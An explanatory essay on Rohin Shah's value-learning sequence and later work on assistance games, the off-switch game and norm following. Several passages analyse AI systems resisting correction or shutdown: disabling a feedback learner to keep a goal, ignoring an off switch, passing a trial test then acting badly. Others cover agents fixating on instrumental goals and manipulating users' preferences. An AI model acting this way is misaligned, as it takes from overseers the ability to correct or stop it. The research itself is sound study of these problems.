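# Rohin Shah on narrow value learning, human-AI interaction and following human norms

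## What is narrow value learning, and how does it differ from learning all human values?

In value learning, an AI system tries to infer what people want from evidence such as their actions, their choices between options or their answers to questions. The alternative is for a programmer to write the goal down, but hand-written goals have often left out something that mattered. Researchers distinguish ambitious value learning, which aims to capture everything humans care about, from narrow value learning, which aims only for good behaviour in some limited area.

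Between October 2018 and February 2019, Rohin Shah published *Value Learning*, a sequence of his own posts and reprinted posts by others, on a discussion site for alignment researchers. He was then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah* page, he started in program synthesis and joined the centre in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. In 2026, interviewers at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, introduced him as head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. The early posts in the sequence collect arguments that ambitious value learning is very hard. The later ones are about what to build instead, starting with narrow value learning.

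A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions, and designers train or build an AI system to score highly on it. A chess program, for example, might get 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. A utility function is more demanding because it is meant to specify what is best in every possible situation, using a single scoring of outcomes. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the usual training problem by inferring a reward function from the behaviour of someone assumed to be pursuing one. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the IRL problem to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. A corrigible system tries to help its overseer and is open to correction.

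### Why learning all human values looked so hard

In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah described the ambitious project as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour, which an AI system could then maximise better than people can. He granted the project unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to put a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of how they got there, and watch what they do.

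Even then, human error is a problem. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, which Shah reprinted in the sequence, alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined having a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any series of observations. He thought the problem of getting from that table to any reasonable account of what the person wants was still unsolved. A perfect model of human behaviour only lets a machine mimic humans. To do better than they do, it has to identify which of their actions were mistakes, and the standard assumption that people choose well, with some random noise, describes human behaviour poorly.

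In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong proved that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to infer a person's preferences without an assumption about how people err. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Someone who always picks tea over coffee may like tea and choose well, like coffee and choose as badly as possible, or care about neither and pick tea regardless. Favouring simple explanations does not rule out the perverse ones, because they are about as simple as the sensible one, and some are simpler.

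Shah argued that new situations pose a separate problem, because people have not yet developed criteria for judging circumstances nobody has faced. One commenter added that different life experiences would make someone a different person with different values, and asked where a single utility function could then be found. Shah answered that anyone who believes this has good reason to think the whole framework of a true human utility function is doomed. He also came to doubt that advanced AI must have a utility function, and to think that any system meant to do good over the long term needs continuing feedback from people.

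### Behaviour that people want, in some domain

In *What is narrow value learning?* (January 2019), Shah defined narrow value learning as any method that produces behaviour people want within some domain, without the expectation that the behaviour will generalise to new circumstances. He deliberately defined it by what the system does, whether or not it represents preferences, so that it would include methods such as imitation that never represent preferences explicitly. He still expected that any method able to reach human-level intelligence would have to infer preferences, perhaps implicitly.

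Imitation is the simplest case. The system copies a supervisor, so it performs no better than the supervisor. A system can also learn from comparisons, where a person looks at two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. People can often recognise a good performance that they could not give themselves, so this system can end up better than its teacher. It can also learn jobs that people would prefer not to demonstrate, such as handling hot objects.

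Shah thought nearly all work on IRL was narrow, even though inferring a reward function sounds like part of the ambitious project. Early IRL algorithms tried to match features of a demonstration, not exceed it, and the few meant to generalise to different conditions targeted fairly small differences. Shah still saw a reason to infer a reward instead of copying actions directly, as behavioural cloning does: IRL should need less data and generalise a little better. A commenter added a case where the two methods differ even with plenty of data. Suppose a person does X half the time and Y half the time, and the system can predict the details of X but not of Y. Behavioural cloning will do X half the time and a garbled attempt at Y the other half, while IRL will infer that X gets a decent reward and stick to X.

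Each narrow method has a domain where it gives sensible results, so Shah could rank methods by how general that domain is. A system that works out which food someone likes ranks near the bottom, while one that works out a person's life goals and helps achieve them, in both the short and the long term, ranks near the top. If the domain grows to include every possible input, the result looks a lot like ambitious value learning. Shah admitted to an annoying mismatch, since he had described ambitious value learning as a definition of the best behaviour and narrow value learning as behaviour one can observe. The most general narrow learner is therefore ambitious value learning plus a working method of producing that behaviour in a real machine.

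So "narrow" is a matter of degree, and the word can mislead. A system that learns a person's life goals still counts as narrow by this definition, as long as nobody relies on it outside the conditions it has learned from.

### Christiano's definition

Christiano drew the line differently in a 2015 essay that Shah also reprinted, basing it on which of a person's goals the system learns. An ambitious learner acquires the user's preferences about very long-term outcomes, well enough to carry on if the user died. Over months and years, it might pursue different subgoals from the user's. A narrow learner picks up the user's subgoals and instrumental values, which are things the user wants as a means to something else. For example, it learns that the user is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday and would like to avoid inconveniencing anyone. It may correct mistakes that she would recognise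 as mistakes, but it doesn't try to reorganise her week to serve her deepest values.

Christiano recognized the worry that narrow tasks, such as organizing someone's calendar, seem far removed from the long-term planning people will want from machines once they can plan much better than humans. He offered three reasons to think the narrow approach can do more than it seems to.

His first reason was that some instrumental goals are very broad. People want to stay in effective control of the AI systems they deploy, to acquire resources and influence, and to better understand the world and their own wishes. A system could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals. It need not lose out to less restrained systems, and whatever it gained would stay under human control. Its designers would need a robust notion of "meaningful control", but not to resolve dilemmas that people feel torn about.

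He also argued that a system that cannot infer what someone wants for the distant future might still infer enough to help her think about it, by catching errors that run against her short-term aims as she deliberates. The corrected deliberation could then serve as a better definition of what she values. Another argument was that people could bootstrap. Working with AI assistants, they may be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves, so help with short-term goals could be all they need.

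Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing participant in alignment debates, doubted the argument from process. He suggested that human deliberation may turn out well only because people are constrained. He gave the example of someone who wants to modify himself to be completely certain that God exists. He can't, so he keeps thinking and eventually sees that such certainty was a bad idea. A helper that granted the wish would have ended the deliberation it was supposed to support. This seems right, and it would apply to any assistant that removes obstacles without knowing how they were helping.

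Shah's definition counts a behavioural clone that behaves well in its domain as a narrow value learner, but Christiano's does not, because the clone learns actions and no goals. When a commenter pointed this out, Shah replied that he had deliberately used one term for both definitions because he thought they pointed at the same thing. He argued that a clone good enough to work effectively in a domain would need to have learned the relevant instrumental goals. That is plausible for capable systems but less so for simple ones. A program that copies steering movements well enough to hold a lane may not have learned anything worth calling a goal.

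### How would the system know that money had become worthless?

Dai's main objection was that instrumental values depend on circumstances. He would stop valuing US dollars if he could no longer buy things with them, and he asked how a system that had learned to value dollars on his behalf would find out that this had happened. Shah replied that by default it wouldn't. He said someone would have to actively keep the learner on track, and he knew of no literature on how to do that.

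Dai asked who that somebody would be. If the dollar collapsed, would the user have to foresee that the system might sell everything else she owned for dollars, and quickly give it new training data? What if she was asleep? Shah thought a system could probably work out when it needed more data. He was also picturing a milder change than a currency collapse, where a person's priorities shift slightly and errors build up if the system never adjusts. Until it adjusted, the system could carry on as before and, where unsure, keep its user's options open.

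Dai did not think a narrow learner would automatically learn to "keep options open". The rule looks simple to someone who knows the final goals, but a narrow learner does not know them. He compared it to a large multiplication table, which someone who understands multiplication can easily extend but someone who has memorised the entries as separate facts cannot. Shah partly agreed, saying that with a short enough time horizon, a system might do better in expectation by betting on the most likely goal than by preserving options. He asked Dai to treat most of what he was saying as speculation.

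The crux was a distinction Dai drew between two things a system might learn about resources. It could learn how much each resource is worth per gram under the conditions it has seen, which is fairly easy but will not generalise. Or it could learn the general concept of a resource and apply it in a world it has never seen. Shah said he meant something closer to the general concept, at roughly the level people manage with each other. Dai answered that people manage this because they already have a fairly good idea of each other's final values. How could anyone weigh resources against each other in a novel situation without some notion of what they are for?

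Shah largely accepted this. He expected the system to have some information about its users' final values, such as that they don't want to die and probably prefer happiness to suffering. It would use this information to interpret their narrower aims, but could not turn it into a function to maximise. Dai suggested that narrow value learning was then an "algorithmic implementation of corrigibility", a way to program a system to help as a good human assistant does, knowing roughly what the boss cares about without trying to maximise it. Shah much preferred that description to any earlier one, though it still seemed slightly wrong to him and he could not say why. He also thought people might learn from the research which properties to look for in later systems, even if nobody ever used the algorithms. Dai complained that it had taken many questions to get this explanation, and Shah agreed that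 it belonged in the sequence.

Later work mostly supports Dai on the need for final values, while making Shah's hope look more achievable. In IRL, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that expert behaviour in a fixed environment determines a reward function only up to a "potential", a quantity attached to each state whose increases the reward adds and whose decreases it subtracts. For example, a reward that adds dollars received and subtracts dollars spent can produce the same behaviour as one that counts only what the dollars buy, and the data can't distinguish the two until dollars can no longer buy things. Observing people in several different environments helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments guarantee transfer, even where the reward remains partly undetermined.

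The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) addresses the question of generalisation in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, pointing out that people predict each other's values in situations the other person has never considered. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from more basic values, such as health. His formula is V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ), where r(o) is what an outcome is worth in itself and Impact is the difference it makes, by the person's own beliefs, to the chances of other things she values. In Dai's example, once having dollars makes no difference to what their owner can get, every Impact term falls to zero and so does the dollars' value. A system built this way would detect the collapse without new training data, provided it had information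 about the economy and a decent model of what its user wanted money for. But de Font-Reaulx offers a proposal, not a working system, and he leaves open what it should do when someone's values rest on false beliefs.

Shah also told Dai that he would like to see an analysis of a human whose reward changes over time for reasons outside the AI system's control. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a human whose reward changes, but lets the system cause some of the change. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. A system that maximises his satisfaction moment by moment accepts a score of −100 for the first exposure, because every later one earns +100. Sticking to Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but would lock in a conspiracy theorist's preferences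 if he started as one. All eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compared either encouraged unwanted influence or were so cautious that doing nothing was often optimal. The slow drift in priorities that Shah described is therefore harder to deal with than he suggested, since the system may be causing it.

### Means mistaken for ends

Dai worried about what happens when the world changes, but more recent work suggests that a system can go badly wrong by treating instrumental goals as ends even when the world stays the same. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied systems that learn a reward function from human choices and then maximise it. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables or she may be looking after her health. An assistant that can't tell the difference will cook her more vegetables even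 if her reason is health and it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

The model has three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M. The agent can reach the terminal goal only through the instrumental goal, and it then returns to the common state, which it can leave with only a small probability ε at each step. If M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves on when it can spends an average of 15 out of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the others, so its average reward is (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.1 per step. This is the best possible average. The worst is −1, which the agent gets by going to the instrumental goal and staying there.

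Suppose the learned reward also includes some of each state's *value*, the future reward that a person expects from it. The instrumental goal has a high value because the payoff is one step away, and the agent can keep collecting that value for as long as it stays there. With the numbers above, a mixture containing about 13 per cent value is enough to make staying forever the best policy under this learned reward. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, a large enough M and a small enough ε produce the worst possible outcome.

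They also showed how such a mixture arises. A common way of learning from comparisons assumes that people judge a stretch of behaviour by the reward within it. If people also consider where the behaviour leads, and the learner compares single steps from the same starting point with unlimited data, the reward it learns is exactly the value function plus a constant. In the three-state model, this reward guarantees the worst outcome whenever M is above a low threshold, about 1.08 for ε = 1/15.

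Marklund and colleagues ran no new experiment, and their theorems about severe misalignment cover only this small model. They said their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real cases. Their best practical evidence came from Atari agents that other researchers trained on learned rewards in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also described a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that keeps coaxing patients into one-minute abstentions because a cured patient would stop coming.

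In the dispute between Dai and Shah, this counts against narrow learners that put a person's subgoals into a reward function and then maximise it hard over a long period. It applies much less to imitation, or to the appointment-scheduling assistant, which does not search for unusual ways to get reward. It also strengthens the case for Shah's concession to Dai that the system needs some understanding of what the subgoals are for.

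*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposed fitting both a reward function, for what people want, and a value function, for what they expect to happen next, to their choices. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach some treasure and prefers that it walk left, off the edge of a grid, because she wrongly believes the grid wraps around. A method that assumes her beliefs are correct will conclude that she likes the left-hand edge. Marklund and Van Roy's method attributes the preference to her expectations and recovers her goal, and in simulations it did so even when the person's beliefs were wrong. But it may not separate wants from expectations cleanly enough. Marklund and colleagues later warned that perfect separation may be too difficult, and in their three-state model, even a little remaining confusion between the two was enough to cause harm.

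## Why must an AI keep learning from people, and will it accept correction?

In his post on human-AI interaction, Shah explained why a narrow learner needs ongoing guidance from people. He compared the problem to programming a car without sensors to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. In principle, a programmer could work out every turn of the wheel in advance by predicting the weather, the friction along every stretch of road and the movements of every other car, but in practice small errors would add up until the car left the road. A car with sensors can detect when it drifts and steer back, so its programmer has far less to predict.

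Control theory, the mathematics of such systems, supports this. For many motion tasks, engineers can prove that a controller with feedback will reach its goal safely even if an adversary pushes against it, provided the adversary's force is limited. Without feedback, the adversary can usually make a given plan fail.

Ambitious value learning settles the utility function in advance, so it is like the car without sensors. Shah therefore thinks that a system acting over a long period (he had centuries in mind) needs continuing feedback as people's circumstances change. The feedback doesn't have to be explicit instructions every few moments. But even if the system consults idealised or simulated people, they must have experiences like those of real people, or their feedback will go out of date.

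Shah named two limits to this. One is that people may be unable to judge the questions a much more capable system asks them. He was optimistic about this limit because if the remaining questions are too hard for anyone to answer, people have probably already settled the simple parts of the reward, and so have probably dealt with existential risk. Better tools would also help, such as AI systems that do some of the thinking for the person giving feedback. His first argument assumes that the easy questions come first, which they may not. For example, it can be hard to tell whether a long program has a hidden flaw even when everyone agrees on what the program is for.

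The other limit is that the driver knows she is going to Los Angeles, while people do not fully know what they want. Shah had less of an answer to this. He said someone also has to manage how people learn what they want, and he saw worries about manipulation as part of this problem.

### Why the obvious design fails

The simplest way to build in feedback is to keep an estimate of the reward function, update it as people respond, and always choose the action that scores best on the current estimate. Suppose an assistant makes one drink a day for 30 days, and its current estimate gives coffee 1 point and tea 0. It predicts that after ten days its user's feedback will change the estimate to favour tea. If it lets that happen, it will make coffee for ten days and tea for twenty, which scores 10 on the current estimate. If it disables the part that learns from feedback, it will make coffee for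 all 30 days and score 30.

This is an example of a convergent instrumental subgoal, an aim, such as survival or keeping one's goal unchanged, that helps with almost any final goal. Shah also thought the design itself was odd, because the system always treats the expected change in its reward as an obstacle.

A commenter suggested three repairs. Designers could build the system's model of the world so that feedback sits in a realm that no physical action can affect. They could tell the system that people's disapproval of tampering outweighs anything it could gain by tampering. Or they could make rewards larger when the system is more certain they are correct, which would give it a reason to keep learning. Shah replied that he had been describing the default implementation. He found the second idea promising and had not thought of it before. He also agreed that uncertainty, which the third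 idea relies on, could help. The first idea looks weakest because what happens to people does affect the feedback they give, so the system would have to hold a false belief that a capable system might well correct.

### Planning with uncertainty about the reward

Shah's next post took up uncertainty about the reward. The simple design chooses actions using a reward estimate that it knows will change. A system could instead hold a probability distribution over reward functions and account for what it will learn later. If the drinks assistant assigns equal probability to coffee and tea being the favourite, either drink is worth an expected half a point a day, or 15 points over the month with the learner disabled. If it expects to learn the answer after ten days, the expected total rises to 25 points, with 5 from the first ten days and 20 from the rest, so it now has a reason to keep the learner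 running.

The formal model behind the post is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the first version of what researchers now call an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as a game M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩ between a human H and a robot R:

- S is the set of world states, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
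- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward when the true parameter is θ.
- P₀ is the distribution from which the game draws the first state and θ, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

Only the human sees θ. Both players know P₀, see the world state and each other's actions, and receive the same reward. Both therefore gain if the human teaches θ and the robot learns it.

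Good teaching can differ from doing the task well. In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make office supplies, and a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.51 and the robot starts out thinking every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. From that choice, the robot would infer only that θ is above one half, guess about 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary IRL misses such signals because it assumes that people act as if no robot were watching.

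Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent planning when it cannot see everything that matters. The hidden state consists of the world state and θ, and the robot's current belief about θ is all it needs to remember from the past.

The model excludes both of the limits Shah had named. It assumes that Alice, his name for the human, knows her reward from the start and that it never changes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the first assumption and studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning from experience which options are rewarding.

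### The off-switch game

A system that has an incentive to keep learning might still refuse to be switched off, because, as Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that has an action in mind but is unsure what it is worth to the human. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and let her decide whether to switch the robot off. If she is perfectly rational, she stops the action exactly when it would harm her, so deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

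People make mistakes, though. Suppose the AI assigns probability p, at least one half, to the action being worth +10, and 1 − p to it being worth −10. Acting at once has expected value 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1). If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring has expected value 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e). Deferring therefore beats acting only if e is below 1 − p, which means the AI thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

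| AI's confidence p | Act at once | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time | Defers only if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 0.05 |

The same person, with the same error rate, can stop the first AI but not the second, only because the second is more confident. The calculation gives the same result whether or not that confidence is justified.

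In the paper's more realistic model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the AI's belief about the action's value U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C). Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ measures how strongly her decision responds to the action's value, and C is the event that she overrules the AI's best guess. Uncertainty and a responsive human favour deferring, while expecting the action to be very good or very bad counts against it.

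In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty made the robot less useful, and that the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from, so designers cannot simply make the AI as uncertain as possible. Deference is not always desirable either. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore requires only that an agent not try to prevent shutdown requests in circumstances C, and someone then has to specify C.

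### Obedience and wrong models

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that treats a series of orders from a human as evidence about her reward, then does what it thinks best. If its model of her is right, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, matching it only if she never makes mistakes. It does better partly by disobeying, and as it learns, it ends up following her orders only when they are best.

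All this depends on the robot's model of what the human cares about. In the simulations, each action had ten features that the human might care about. A robot whose model left some of them out obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than a blindly obedient one.

A wrong model can make an order impossible for a robot to follow. In one small example, three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the robot models the reward as a weighted sum of the two features. No choice of weights makes the middle action the single best, so the robot never carries out an order to take it. If the middle action is to stop, the robot treats every order to stop as a mistake.

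Milli and colleagues recommended erring on the side of obedience for now. They also proposed a test in which the robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model would have led it to follow the human's first orders. If not, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this test reduced the damage caused by features missing from the robot's model.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the programmers make a mistake in the reward function. In his game, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1, with θ equally likely to be 0 or 1. The AI's code has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error that makes it compute 2 + 52θ instead. When θ = 1, the faulty AI computes a value of 54 for the risky action, but the true value is −50. The error and θ = 1 occur together 5 per cent of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected total.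 Even if every other case yielded the maximum of 2, the expected total would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so no human strategy makes the AI worth running.

Adding an off switch that the AI can ignore changes nothing. The faulty AI learns from the order to shut down, but no belief about θ makes shutting down look better to it. The earlier theorems do not cover this case because they assume the AI's beliefs about the reward are correct given the evidence.

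If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey shutdown orders, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it does something else, for an expected value of 0.9. But the problem returns if the AI can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Rewarding the AI for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. Compensating it for the reward it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch would reduce its reward, but fails if avoiding the switch would increase its reward even slightly, for instance by letting it use the switch's parts for something else.

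Carey also found a flaw in the trial-period test. Suppose the AI's model of the world treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The AI will predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then perform the bad action every time. Carey wanted a small, separately verified shutdown module that would keep working despite large mistakes elsewhere in the system. That seems the right lesson, since people use an off switch when they suspect that another part of the system has gone wrong.

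### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the AI can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that an AI with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the worked example, an AI that could learn the truth without any loss would act only when the action was good, for an expected payoff of 10p. Deferring to the human gives it 10(p − e), which is less if the human ever makes a mistake.

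An AI could also infer what people want from the state in which they leave their surroundings. Shah described research on this in an interview on the podcast TalkRL. A robot that finds fragile vases intact on tables can guess that someone wants them unbroken, without watching or asking anyone.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this the problem of fully updated deference. An AI defers because it can still learn from people, so it has no reason to defer once it has learned everything it can. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI asks what the colour is, learns that it is red, and starts making red paperclips without letting anyone switch it off.

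Russell answered in the same article that an AI could be certain of such a goal only if its designers had given every other goal zero probability at the outset. He also objected to the assumption that "disable the switch and keep observing" has no downside, because observing can use scarce resources or get in people's way. Unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, the AI has reason to ask first. And if the AI's final goal were so close to the true one that people got 99.9 per cent of the possible value, they would still be far better off than they would be on their own.

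Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He added that the AI can foresee this point and protect itself in advance. He expected any learning rule that people now know how to state to end up far from human values. According to the article, the central disagreement is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct.

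Russell's 99.9 per cent case assumes that a small error in the goal produces a small loss, but in the three-state model described earlier, a slight confusion of means with ends led to the worst possible outcome. Russell's point about asking first is stronger, but it also depends on the AI's model giving enough weight to the harm its observing might do.

Shah had made the same conditional argument in 2019. If the set of possible rewards includes the true one with enough weight, and the system is intelligent and works as intended, then an attempt to switch it off is strong evidence that it is doing something bad, and it should stop. Even if it disables the switch, it does so because it can work out what people want better than they can, and they end up better off. He therefore thought the problem was a misspecified set of rewards. People want an AI that accepts shutdown because they may have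 misspecified the rewards, and reward uncertainty alone does not protect them from that mistake. On this reading, Carey and Yudkowsky were describing the case in which Shah also thought the method fails.

Shah also did not think CIRL was a blueprint. Hadfield-Menell had described it to him as a definition of how a human and a robot can be rational together when preferences are fixed and both can see the whole state of the world. Shah compared this to expected utility theory, which helps people think about human choices even though no human follows it exactly. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell agreed with the host that assistance games are a method of analysis that makes designers notice the problems of specifying what they want. Shah later wrote that his work had moved to a different problem: even if researchers knew how an agent should reason, they would not know how to get a neural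 network to reason that way.

### What later work on assistance games found

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and nine co-authors, including Russell, compared assistance with the usual approach of learning a reward first and then acting on it. Garber, Subramani and colleagues summarise the argument in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*: assistance combines learning and acting in a single policy, which allows behaviour such as active learning to emerge. For example, a robot baking a pie for someone who is out can make the crust now and ask about the filling when she gets home. The 2020 paper also showed that if the human's way of behaving is fixed, finding the robot's best response amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which let later researchers apply existing planning methods.

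In work presented in 2025, Garber and colleagues dropped the assumption that the human can see everything the AI sees. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI has written code that suits one version, and only the AI knows which. The four combinations of code and operating system are equally likely. Code for the old version is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Code for the new version is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and 5 on version 2.0.

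If the AI always asks before running the code, the user's best plan is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The AI and user do better if the AI runs old-version code immediately and asks only about new-version code, for an average of 7/4. So even with a perfectly rational human and no mistakes in the reward, the best policy sometimes has the AI act without asking her.

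An AI can always defer without loss if the human already knows everything relevant that it knows, or if it can tell her all of it. Otherwise, giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can make the AI defer less often, though it never lowers the payoff under the best policies. *Human Control* (2023) also relies on an assumption about information, since one of the four conditions under which it proves CIRL safe to shut down is that the AI knows what the human has observed. This dependence on shared information seriously limits the original result, because the AI systems that people most need to be able to switch off are likely to know a great deal that their overseers do not.

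Shah had also called assistance games extremely hard to solve at scale, because a system trained by deep reinforcement learning has to work out what the person wants while coordinating with her. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues made substantial progress on this in *AssistanceZero* (2025). Their assistant, which can't see the plan, helps someone build a house in the video game *Minecraft*. The task has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies.

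An assistant trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own blocks, with a further adjustment, raised its share of the house to about 7 per cent, but Laidlaw and colleagues warned that such an assistant might learn to stop the human from building. Their own method separates the two tasks Shah had described. One part of a neural network predicts the goal and another predicts the human's next move, and the assistant uses both to plan ahead. In tests with a simulated human, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

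Real players rated this assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed the others like them.

This is good evidence that large assistance games can be solved, and it answers part of MIRI's complaint that nobody knew how to fit them into modern training. But the players worked from a fixed blueprint and the reward was exact, so the study did not test what happens when the goal is unclear or the set of rewards is wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues sketched a version for chatbots in which one language model plays the user and another judges whether the assistant completed the user's task. Errors by that judge would reintroduce the problem of a misspecified reward.

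*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the same human and assistant play repeatedly. The assistant sees only the human's actions. The paper measures the assistant's success by how far the pair falls short of the best joint strategy in hindsight.

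## Could an AI avoid catastrophe by following human norms?

In a January 2019 post on following human norms, Shah argued that it may be enough to build AI systems that never make a mistake bad enough to end the process of improving AI, because steady progress would eventually lead to systems that do what people want. He divided value learning into learning what to do and learning what not to do. Ordinary AI research will keep making progress on what to do, he argued, but learning what not to do needs extra work because catastrophe happens when a system doesn't know this.

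People learn what not to do from norms, the shared and often unwritten expectations of a group. Children learn not to litter, take other people's things or say certain things in public. Shah hoped that AI systems could infer and follow such norms.

Shah thought learning to follow norms was probably not narrow value learning. A narrow learner mostly learns what to do and can learn from a single person, whereas norms mostly rule things out and belong to groups. He still included the post in the sequence because value learning techniques might also help infer norms.

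If the approach works, people stay in control of the future and use AI systems as tools for making better decisions and technology. The result would look like superhuman intelligence from today's point of view. If people still wanted an AI to settle space and arrange it according to their values without supervision, they could take time to work out those values and solve the alignment problem for goal-directed systems before building one.

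Shah had several reasons to think norms are easier to learn than values. People do not fully know their own values, but they learn their society's norms quite well, which proves that the problem can be solved. Researchers also have many examples of norms, so they can test a system on them today. Shah was comparing norms only with ambitious value learning, and he did not claim that they would be easier to work with than, say, corrigibility.

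The argument has a gap, because an AI could know exactly what people forbid and do it anyway. Humans show that norms can be both learned and followed, but people follow them because of motives such as guilt and the fear of losing a job, and a machine has neither by default.

### What a contract leaves unsaid

Shah drew on *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which compares a reward function to an employment contract. An ideal contract would set the worker's pay for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves terms unstated. Neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons: designers cannot think of everything, further engineering costs money,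 and some goals are beyond what anyone can yet turn into a reward. The paper concludes that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

Their main example is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function gives the vase no weight. A human worker on the same terms walks around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but courts and customs have added an implied term that she shouldn't break them. She knows that if she broke one, she could lose money, her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed.

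The implied term depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. If the patients believe the vase is sacred and that breaking it will anger the gods, they care a great deal. A general instruction to disturb as little as possible would be wrong in the first case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore thought that building a community's particular norms into a machine was as impossible as writing a complete contract. Shah took them to mean that the norms couldn't be written down, but might still be learned. That fits their proposal that a robot should be able to read a community's norms, whatever they are.

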